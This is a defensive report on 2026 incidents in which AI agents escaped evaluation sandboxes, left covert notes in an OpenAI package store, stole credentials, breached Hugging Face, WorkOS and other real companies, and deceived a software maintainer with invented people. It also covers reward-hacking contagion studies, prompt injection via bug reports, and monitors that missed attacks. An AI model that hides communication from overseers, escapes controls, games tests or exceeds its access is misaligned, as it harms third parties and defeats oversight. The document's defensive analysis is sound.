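The same paper tested a similar case with an agent based on GPT-5.1. Without a safeguard, scripts in the build system leaked secrets in all ten runs. When a policy check examined the scripts first, none of the ten runs leaked secrets, and the agent completed its task every time. These runs were also shorter because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls. The test covered one artificial scenario with one model, and ten runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. A check that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of producing ten clean runs.

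An operator can avoid much of the problem by separating testing from release. Machines that test proposed changes should have no production credentials, and the system that installs new versions should accept only changes that somebody has approved. The agent should also be unable to edit the instructions that determine what the build system runs.

Approval can also come too late. Podala Narasimha's design has agents propose changes for a person to review, which is usually safer than letting them change the cluster directly. But many build systems start testing a proposal as soon as somebody submits it, as happened with the agents' draft change at Hugging Face, so the tests can do harm before anyone reviews the proposal.

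### What separation costs

Separate systems need separate copies of many services, and somebody has to maintain each copy. If a company replaces one package store with 20, it has to install every security update 20 times. If each copy has a 2% chance of missing an update, there is about a 33% chance that at least one copy stays vulnerable (1 − 0.98^20). An intruder who takes over that copy reaches only a twentieth of the workloads, so the company may still be better off, provided the copies don't share credentials or administrators. Automatic updates would reduce the extra work, but the system that installs them can change every copy, so an intruder who controlled it could use it to move between them.

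Both of Microsoft's breaches involved a system that had not been kept up to date. One was the old test account, and the other was the consumer key system, which Microsoft had never switched to the automatic key replacement it used for organisations. Companies tend to pay more attention to their newest and most important systems, and separating those from the rest encourages them to assume that a breach elsewhere won't matter. If a forgotten link joins the two sides, an intruder can enter through the neglected side and cross to the other.

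Podala Narasimha notes that waiting for approval also delays repairs. An agent that plans changes from another agent's summary may miss details in the original logs. Engineers frustrated by these limits may ask for exceptions, and each exception can become a new link between the two sides.

A company that can't separate everything should probably start by isolating its signing keys and control plane, since an intruder who gets those can get past most other barriers between systems. Next, it could give untrusted workloads, such as hacking tests, their own copies of the services they need. Ordinary research workloads that use similar data and have similar permissions can share a package store at much lower risk, as long as the store can't reach anything the workloads can't.

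## Keeping trouble from spreading between agents

Even when an operator limits each agent separately, the agents can do more harm together than any one of them could alone. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't access the internet, and another can access the internet but can't read the records. If both can use the same folder, the first can leave the records there and the second can send them out. Messages between agents can combine their access in the same way, and so can memory that persists between sessions. Agents that run on the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, even if they never communicate.

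### Notes in OpenAI's package store

OpenAI's agents began exchanging notes in May 2026, although nobody had given them a channel for it. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It tried and failed to get out through the internal package store, but wrote a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent lacked a database file it needed for its task. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the store asking for it.

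Other agents found the note and added their own, using the login that many of OpenAI's workloads shared. By 26 May, according to OpenAI, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June, security staff traced an alert to a test whose agents were exchanging messages through the store, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

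*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI deleted the messages after the store broke down on 4 July. On 8 July, agents found another way to leave notes in the rebuilt store. Wijk and colleagues say the agents needed only the permissions for installing packages, and that the store's makers hadn't designed it to keep users' activity separate. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

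Deleting the messages couldn't undo what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the earlier notes were available, and later found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

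Of the tasks that agents discussed in July, 93% came from the 22% of tasks that were unsolved. Removing broken tasks would therefore probably have removed much of the motive, but an operator can't count on finding every broken task.

### Access left behind for the next run

When agents running on a different model regained administrator access to the package store on 19 July, they used the signing key that earlier agents had left there, so they didn't have to repeat the theft. Limiting how long each run lasts does little good if the next run can start where the last one finished.

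An operator can prevent this by giving each run its own writable storage and deleting it when the run ends. If investigators may need the contents, the operator can keep a copy that no agent can open. The operator also has to remove any accounts or software the run created in shared services, and should replace any secrets the run could have copied. A new signing key would have made the copy in OpenAI's store useless, but OpenAI didn't detect the intrusion into its own systems until 19 July, six days after the theft. Routinely replacing such keys between high-risk tests would work even when nobody has noticed a theft.

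Data that several runs need, such as packages and reference files, can be read-only, but this is hard to guarantee because agents could leave notes in the rebuilt store using only ordinary installation permissions. An operator therefore has to check whether anything one run does in a shared service is visible to another, regardless of what the permissions are supposed to allow.

### Cheating that spreads by example

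An agent may also copy bad behaviour that it sees in another agent's work. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments whose designs and predictions were preregistered. The experiments covered six frontier models and about 12,000 distinct agents, or 20,111 if agents in multi-round experiments are counted once per round. Roughly four-fifths of the 20,111 came from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

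Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, where an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

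Rejecting cheats was not enough to stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Even when the reviewer rejected a cheat, other agents could still see in the record a method that passed the tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record seems an obvious remedy, but Vaid hasn't tested it.

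Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid didn't randomly assign agents to have cheating neighbours, so part of that gap may have other causes, such as some problems being easier to cheat on. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

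The effect depends on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani et al., 2026) found that an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied one kind of cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so less than 1% of the time. When GPT-5.5 retried tasks it had failed, its rate rose to as much as 25%. An operator probably can't solve the problem just by choosing one company's models.

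Hu and colleagues also work out when a rare cheat will spread. Suppose each agent sees *k* earlier submissions that passed the tests, and a small fraction *x* of these are cheats. The agent has roughly a *kx* chance of seeing one. If it then copies the cheat with probability θ, and would otherwise pass honestly with probability *u*, the fraction of cheats among the next passing submissions is about

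(*k*θ / *u*) × *x*

Cheating spreads if *k*θ/*u* is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less. For example, with *k* = 5 and θ = 4%, the ratio is 0.4 on a task that agents pass honestly half the time, but 2 on a task they pass honestly 10% of the time. Cheats spread more easily on hard tasks because there is less honest work to dilute them, which fits the focus on unsolved tasks at OpenAI. In some of Hu and colleagues' hard-task experiments, cheating continued after the agent that introduced it had left, so removing that agent may not stop the cheating.

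### From cheating on tests to breaking into systems

The agents in Vaid's study cheated by writing code that gave the answer a faulty test expected. They worked in private copies of the task, and none had to break into a system or use a stolen credential. The study therefore shows that agents will copy a forbidden shortcut, but not that they would copy an attack. It also doesn't show that cheating always becomes a habit, since none of 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

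OpenAI's agents joined an attack that others had started, but this wasn't an experiment, and agents that had sought out a forbidden channel may have been unusually willing to join.

Openly harmful ideas seem to spread less easily. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put one agent with a mission to spread an ideology into a team of six programming agents. A love of whales spread more readily than a belief in AI supremacy, which three of the six models they compared resisted completely. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost fully immune. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited". Cheating on a test may spread more easily because it looks like a way to finish the assigned work, and the attack on Hugging Face may have looked that way too.

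Warnings were less reliable in Vaid's experiments. After an honest teammate warned the others, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one listed as accepted in the record. Agents probably give less weight to a teammate's warning than to the operator's, and neither warning can block an agent from copying a cheat.

### Memory that outlives a session

Many agents keep notes, settings or files between sessions. Anthropic warns that a prompt injection saved in any of these loads again each time the agent starts. Suppose an agent that runs 20 sessions a day reads a malicious web page. Without lasting memory, the damage may end with that session. If the agent copies the page's instructions into its memory and nobody notices for a month, they could affect 600 sessions.

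Restarting a compromised agent may not remove the compromise. In a second set of experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents briefly exchanged messages and then lost their context, the text a model is working from. Ideas still survived because the agents had written them into their memory files, along with instructions to pass them on. Ordinary notes may be less dangerous. In Vaid's study, among new agents that received only their predecessor's notes, 39% cheated if the predecessor had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if it hadn't.

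Anthropic expects operators will need to check saved material for injections at the start of each session. These checks will miss some, so operators should also limit what a poisoned memory can affect. Separate memories for different users and projects would keep one malicious page from influencing all of an agent's work. Dated copies of each memory would let the operator restore a version from before the compromise. The files that set an agent's permissions should be read-only to the agent, since one session could otherwise loosen the limits on every later one.

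### Believing another agent

A company can have one agent read untrusted web pages and pass only the important facts to a second agent with more access. Anthropic says this can isolate the second agent from malicious text. But this can backfire if the second agent trusts a report more than the raw page because the report comes from another agent. If an attacker hijacks the first agent, the second could then be more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than if it had read them on the page itself.

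Models aren't yet good at judging each other's reliability. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent chose routes using reports from four other agents, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could detect the liar by comparing reports, but wasn't warned that any source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

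Telling agents to be more sceptical could cause a different problem by making them discount useful facts from each other. In another test, each member of a group had some facts that the others lacked, and most models chose the right option only 17% to 36% of the time because they didn't share those facts or give them enough weight.

At OpenAI, agents accepted work from other agents that had no authority over them. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to one self-appointed coordinator. Some agents pressed others to join experiments that could ruin their own tasks.

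When one agent reports to another, the safest rule is to trust the report no more than the least reliable material the first agent has read. The operator can also restrict reports to fixed fields, such as a price or a date. A false price can still mislead the second agent, but a price field can't hold a paragraph of instructions. The system should check the second agent's permissions before that agent acts, regardless of what the report contains.

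### More copies, but not more independent checks

Copies of a model that check each other's work are likely to miss the same things, so using several copies is not equivalent to having several reviewers. Anthropic calls agents "low variance". In one of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of a code repository. In another, agents competing for a limited system all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

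If three reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together 0.8% of the time. Real errors overlap much more. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) studied copies of a model judging their teammates in the card game Hanabi. The difficulty of the cases alone predicted that all three copies would be wrong together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as if their errors were independent. At ten times the independent rate, the three reviewers would all be wrong 8% of the time. Agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is right. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which 57% of a three-agent system's errors occurred while the agents agreed.

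Using different models helps only partly, because some cases are hard for all of them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies give the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programs often failed in the same cases even when different agents wrote them in different languages, although many other pairs of programs failed differently.

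Such overlap matters more when someone exploits it. An attacker who finds a message that fools one copy can send it to all of them. If a model is scheming, a copy assigned to review its work may share its goal and approve the work without the two communicating.

A second copy can still catch random slips, especially if it works from the original task. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a reviewer that reads the first agent's code or reasoning may inherit its misunderstanding. Hu and colleagues found that separate AI reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the code had passed the automatic test. The reviewers also rejected some honest work. Anything important should have at least one check that does not depend on a model's judgement, such as hidden tests or a limit on permissions.

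### Separate storage and official channels

Some products already limit what an agent can leave behind. For example, claude.ai uses temporary file systems, and Cowork offers read-only folders. Separate write access also protects agents from each other. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions for rewriting the same program on a machine they all controlled. Although nobody had hijacked them, the agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began disabling each other's accounts and stopping each other's programs. Almost all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but the agents couldn't have done this damage if each had worked on its own copy.

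Isolating agents completely would lose some of the benefit of using a team. Anthropic had 45 agents look for software flaws while sharing a forum, and they found 266. Agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. However, the separate agents had a narrower area to search, and within that area the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the team still found many that the separate agents missed.

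An operator who wants agents to cooperate can give them an official channel that records every message in a log the agents don't control. The channel itself should label each message with its sender, so that no agent can impersonate another, and should let the operator cut off one sender without stopping the rest. It can also limit which agents may contact which others. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, ideologies rarely reached the rest of the team when the first agent could message only one other agent, although the researchers had developed the messages used to spread them for a team in which every agent could message every other.

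OpenAI already had an official collaboration tool, and it thinks training with the tool may have taught agents to look for other ways to cooperate. An official channel therefore works only if the operator also closes the unofficial ones. The official channel does make any remaining unofficial messages easier to classify, since agents with a permitted way to communicate have no legitimate reason to leave notes in a package store.

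## Testing whether the boundaries exist and hold

All the limits described so far work only if someone set them up correctly. In several 2026 incidents, an operator trusted a boundary that existed only in a plan or a prompt, and found out it was missing after an agent had reached someone else's computers.

### Internet access that nobody knew about

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. The security company Irregular built some of the environments. A misconfiguration left the machines connected to the internet, although both companies believed they were offline and Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access.

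Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in July when it searched 141,006 past runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

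In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, so at least one of these environments had been open for about six months before anyone noticed. The first search had found break-ins in only six runs, about one in 23,500. An operator who judged the boundary by this low rate would have thought it was excellent, even though no boundary existed.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept describing the internet as part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Under either explanation, Anthropic believes isolation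 from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. That seems right, since the models got out through an open connection and didn't have to break through any barrier.

A further disclosure in October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server with a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits in its own page-fetching tool. In the last case, Anthropic had set a limit, but it didn't hold. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies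 to secure their systems.

### The same fault at Meta

Meta also used Irregular and thought its model was cut off from the internet. In August, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). According to Shepparton News, Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and said the model had not escaped a sandbox. Meta told the BBC that it would publish more once it had established the facts (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*).

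A testing company that serves several laboratories is a shared service, so one mistake in its set-up can affect all of them. Either laboratory could probably have found this mistake before the first run by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment. Reporting it to Irregular would then have protected the other laboratory too.

### Internet access granted on purpose

The network was set up as intended at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026 the institute ran 122 tests in which seven models attacked simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models. Its incident report records 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of the tests.

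In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. The institute found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases people's vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented it.

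The rates differed greatly between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, out of its 43 (21%), and one to GPT-5.6 Sol, out of its 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined. These figures are not a good estimate of how often agents misbehave in general, because the developers' filters against hacking were off and faulty instructions in some runs led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

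Comparing the network settings with the plan would have found nothing wrong in this case, because the plan itself was out of date. The institute hadn't reconsidered its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding finer network controls and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

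### Customer records at WorkOS

WorkOS sells login and user-management software to other companies. Its sales staff looked up customers with an internal tool that WorkOS meant to keep off the public internet. But the tool's API was open to anyone who found it, and it accepted a predictable credential intended only for developers' own computers.

On 30 October 2026 an agent copied records from the tool in bulk. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), linked the intrusion to a wider rise in attacks by AI agents. Four days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) instead reported that a security researcher had been running a hacking benchmark, and that the agent had escaped its isolated environment and reached WorkOS without the researcher intending it.

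The agent took business contacts, account histories, summaries of sales calls and excerpts from customers' messages. It first got in on 25 October, but WorkOS noticed only after the bulk copying had ended, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. An outside forensics firm confirmed that the agent belonged to the researcher. The claim that the researcher deleted the data and shared it with nobody seems to rest on the researcher's word.

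WorkOS had to investigate, replace credentials and notify customers because someone else's sandbox had failed. It could not test that sandbox, but it could have tested whether its own internal tool was reachable from outside. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger controls, but not this one, so tests of the new platform alone would have passed and missed it. A search for everything the company exposes to the internet is more likely to find a system that people have forgotten to test.

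### Ways to test a boundary

Suppose a sandbox should be able to contact only one package store. An operator can check this in several ways, which find different faults.

The easiest test is to check the configuration. A program can compare the network rules with the intended ones whenever anyone changes a setting. This would catch a rule that allows all outbound traffic. The check can miss a route that depends on settings the program doesn't read, such as those of the package store, and it can't help if another company holds the settings and doesn't share them.

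The operator can also test the boundary from inside the sandbox by running a script that attempts things the boundary should block, such as opening an outside web page, and reports any attempt that succeeds. The operator only needs to know what the boundary should prevent, not how it works. But if the outside page is offline, the attempt will fail even from a sandbox with full internet access, and the test will appear to pass. The operator should therefore also run the script on an unrestricted machine, where the same attempt should succeed.

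Penetration testers attack a system with its operator's permission and report what they find. They can combine small faults in ways that no scripted test covers. But they are expensive, so most companies can't repeat the exercise after every change.

AI agents can do some of the same work continuously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, before the real evaluation begins. If the model succeeds, it should stop and report it. People should supervise the test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The agent in the WorkOS incident was also taking part in a security test, which suggests why these precautions matter.

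Anthropic recommends testing the boundaries at length, because an evaluation may run thousands of times. Suppose a model finds a gap in one run out of 500. Twenty trial runs would have only about a 4% chance of revealing it, but in an evaluation of 5,000 runs the model would almost certainly find it, probably about ten times. The operator would need around 1,500 trial runs for a 95% chance of finding the gap first.

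A scheming model that is testing a sandbox might find a gap and not report it. An operator can roughly check a tester's honesty and skill by planting gaps in a copy of the sandbox. If the tester reports eight of ten planted gaps along with four real ones, it seems to find about 80% of gaps, which suggests that there are five real gaps and one is still hidden. This assumes that the real gaps are no harder to find than the planted ones, and that the model can't tell them apart. A model that could tell them apart could report all the planted gaps and withhold a real one for later use. It is safer to make use of the gaps a model reports, but to treat the absence of further reports as only weak evidence that no gaps remain, and to have a different model look as well.

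### Penetration tests of two agent products

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes what a team at IBM Research found when it attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025. Earlier research had mostly examined open-source agents, and the team wanted to know whether products that go through stricter coding standards and formal reviews have the same weaknesses.

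One product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub, finds the faulty code and proposes a repair. The team had access to the source code and a diagram of the infrastructure, and attacked an isolated copy. It considered attackers who can only file a bug report and attackers who can also change the project's code.

The testers could attack the agent by filing a report. They hid instructions in it that the agent would read but a person viewing the report would not see, and these could distort the repair the agent proposed. The agent could run only commands on an approved list, which the developers had based on the commands it used most in benchmark tests. Some of those commands could start other programs, so the testers could run any command they liked. They could then connect to an outside server and get into cloud storage that held copies of other customers' code.

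The other product let users build their own agents, including tools that ran the users' own code. Because the product ran this code by design, the container around it had to protect everyone else. The team found that the container had no limits on outbound traffic and few on system calls. It also held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Some data stayed in storage after a session ended, and another user might later find it.

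When the team asked what protection they had relied on, the developers of the GitHub assistant said that a user who tags a bug report for the agent consents to everything the agent then does. But users can't consent to instructions they can't see. The developers had also assumed the existing cloud infrastructure was safe because it already hosted other applications. Eykholt and colleagues point out that an ordinary application does a fixed set of things, while an agent writes and runs new code in response to whatever it reads.

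Two products are too few to show how common such weaknesses are. The testers' access to the source code also sped up their work on the assistant, though they believe a determined outsider could have succeeded without it. The tests are more useful for showing which faults take an expert to find. Bypassing the list of approved commands took some skill, but trying a short list of actions that ought to fail would have revealed most of the faults that made the result serious. The table lists such actions, each with a system from this report where trying it should have revealed a gap.

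| Attempt from inside the sandbox | What should happen | Where it would have revealed a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open an outside web page | Refused | The environments that Irregular built for Anthropic and Meta |
| Request credentials from the metadata service | No credentials | A production machine at Hugging Face |
| Read another customer's files | Refused | The GitHub assistant |
| Look for files from an earlier session | Nothing there | The agent-building product |
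| As the sandbox's administrator, open a file outside the shared folder | Refused | Claude Cowork's virtual machine on Macs |

The last attempt has to run with administrator rights, since a test from the agent's ordinary account would have passed on Cowork.

### Who has to do the testing

Each party can test only the part it controls. A model's developer can measure how readily the model looks for a way out. The company that deploys the agent, or an evaluator that tests it, chooses the network rules, credentials and shared folders. A cloud platform can test the isolation between customers and choose safe default settings.

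Gaps are most likely where two parties share responsibility, because each may assume that the other has checked. Anthropic attributes its open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. According to Anthropic, that work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. It had relied largely on one layer of defence for these external evaluations, which was the configuration of the environment.

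Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it follows internally too:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model itself.
- The keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.
- The evaluator verifies the configuration before every evaluation.
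- The evaluator confirms that the task can be solved as intended, since agents often look for other routes when it can't.
- The prompt lists what the agent may and may not touch, and phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a sensible instruction if the network turns out to be open, whereas "you do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to think that real systems are simulated.

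These requests are sensible, but someone still has to check that the promised verification of the boundary took place. The evaluator could send the developer the probe results before each evaluation, or the developer could run its own probe inside the evaluator's environment. Either would have taken Anthropic and Irregular far less work than searching through 141,006 transcripts.

Official advice puts more of the burden on organisations that use agents. The Australian Signals Directorate, for example, advises them to keep agents to low-risk tasks, which reduces the damage that can follow if an untested boundary fails. The UK AI Security Institute addresses organisations that someone else's agent may affect. It advises them to get basic security right, to be careful with code from outsiders and to require Cyber Essentials, a British government security standard, throughout their supply chains.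 WorkOS had no agent of its own in its incident, so only advice for affected organisations would have helped it.

### What a passed test proves

A passed test shows only that a boundary blocked the attempts that were made, from the place and at the time they were made. A later change can weaken the boundary. If such a change is equally likely at any time, it will go unnoticed for half the interval between tests on average, which is about six months with yearly tests and 12 hours with daily ones. For high-risk work, the operator can run the tests at the start of every session and refuse to begin if any attempt gets through. A change made during the session could still go unnoticed until the next one starts.

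More frequent tests do little to find unknown flaws, such as the one in OpenAI's package store, because a script that repeats the same attempts will keep getting refused. Finding such a flaw takes a tester at least as capable as the agent. A sandbox that withstood last year's model may not withstand this year's, so each new model needs a new round of escape attempts, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

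Tests of the model have the same limits. Anthropic's checks before release did not predict how Mythos 5 would behave, because none combined mixed signals about whether the exercise was real with a task that had no permitted solution. In a later simulation of its PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply to real systems, since the exercise really was a simulation. Even a rate of 30% is far too high for an operator to go without the boundary.

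Searches of past activity can also give false reassurance. Anthropic's July search missed the January incident because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious, which is much better evidence than the first search provided. A review by a different company's model would have been better still. When Anthropic tried some of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, they missed the attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

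## Noticing, stopping and recovering

A boundary can pass every test and still fail later. The damage then grows until somebody notices the compromise, decides how to respond and cuts off the agent's access, so how far it spreads depends partly on how long those steps take.

The agents expanded their access at Hugging Face over several hours. According to OpenAI, they first ran a command on one of the company's workers at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. By 17:58 they had confirmed that they controlled several workers. At 20:18 they took the VPN key, and shortly before midnight they read the secret for the tool that manages access to the clusters. Shutting them out within two hours would probably have limited the harm to some workers and the credentials on them.

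A boundary that eventually fails is still useful if it delays the agent for long enough. Let *N*, *D* and *C* be the times a company needs to notice, decide and cut access, and let *P* be the time the agent needs to get past the next boundary. The compromise stops at that boundary if

*N* + *D* + *C* < *P*

The agents took about four hours to get from their first command to the VPN key. A company that needed an hour to notice, half an hour to decide what to do and an hour to cut access would have stopped them before they got the key.

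### OpenAI's alerts in June and July

The table breaks down OpenAI's delays, using the times in its technical report. The last column is partly a matter of judgement, because investigating an alert involves both noticing and deciding.

| From | To | Interval | Mainly a delay in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over the package store, 26 June, 20:15 | Alert about network scanning, 27 June | 4 to 28 hours | Noticing |
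| Alert, 27 June | Staff find the compromise, 5 July, 19:50 | About 8 days | Deciding |
| Staff find the compromise, 5 July, 19:50 | Rebuilt store comes online, 6 July, 01:16 | 5.4 hours | Cutting access |
| Hacking tests resume, 7 July | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July, 00:06 | A day at most | Deciding (the tests resumed too soon) |
| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July, 00:06 | Decisive alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11.5 days | Noticing |
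| Decisive alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Staff begin stopping the tests, 17:37 | 5.6 hours | Deciding |
| Staff begin stopping the tests, 19 July, 17:37 | Staff delete an administrator account the agents had made that day, 20 July, 00:55 | 7.3 hours | Cutting access |

About 23 days passed between the takeover and when OpenAI began stopping the tests for good. About half of that delay came from failing to notice, and about a third came from the decision on 27 June. Faster ways to cut access would have saved only hours.

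The 27 June alert came from a security tool that had spotted agents scanning the research network for open services. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the package store as a message board and a route to other systems, but the staff on call let the test continue. As Horatau points out, only an outage on 4 July prompted a real investigation. Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. The responders' findings from 27 June had apparently not reached the people in charge of the repair.

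The on-call staff's job was harder than it looks in hindsight, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. An alert about scanning could mean an attack on the assigned target or on the company. Responders need a rule based on where the activity happens, such as pausing any test whose agents scan anything but their assigned target.

Stopping the test on 27 June probably would not have saved Hugging Face by itself. OpenAI's repairs in early July didn't contain agents for long. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July, but an agent succeeded by another route less than two days later. The decision to resume seems to have mattered more, because agents could still contact a store with an internet connection.

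During the 11.5 days that followed, OpenAI also received a warning from outside. Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI wrote the next day to ask, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) recounts how the two companies made the connection. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. The name of OpenAI's package store also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. If the companies had compared technical details on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they moved through its systems on the 19th.

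Much of the damage on 19 July came after the alert. OpenAI took 5.6 hours to begin stopping the tests, and in that time agents read the 956 stored secrets and took over the live test targets. The alert was about unusual requests from identities linked to the package store. Responders didn't connect it to the hacking tests at first, so they didn't know which jobs to stop. It also arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July had come on a weekend too.

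### Hugging Face's weekend

The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from Saturday to Monday. The company's detection system uses a language model to sort through security signals, and Hugging Face says that correlating several of these signals flagged the compromise. But according to Hatagale's analysis for the security company SecureLayer7, *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, the system did not rate the alert as serious enough to page the on-call team, which delayed the response.

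noze reads the same events differently and says that the signals never came together into one picture. Hugging Face's own disclosure fits Hatagale's reading better. On that reading the software noticed the attack, but nobody who could act on it knew in time. A company measuring its own delay should therefore stop the clock on noticing only when a person with the authority to act has seen the alert.

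The agents' last recorded action came about 58 hours after the first leak from a worker, and after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Hatagale suggests measuring detection delay by the number of actions an attacker completes rather than by hours. A company can replay the recorded attack in a test system to see which action sets off its alarm, and check whether an ordinary data-processing job sets it off too. On 11 July the agents averaged about 320 actions an hour, so even a half-hour delay would have allowed about 160. Most of those actions achieved nothing, however, so the count is a better measure of speed than of harm.

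Responders also have to work out what the intruder took, or they won't know what to revoke. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for this, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on its own machines. This reduced days of analysis to hours and avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the full analysis recovered. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run on their own machines before they need it.

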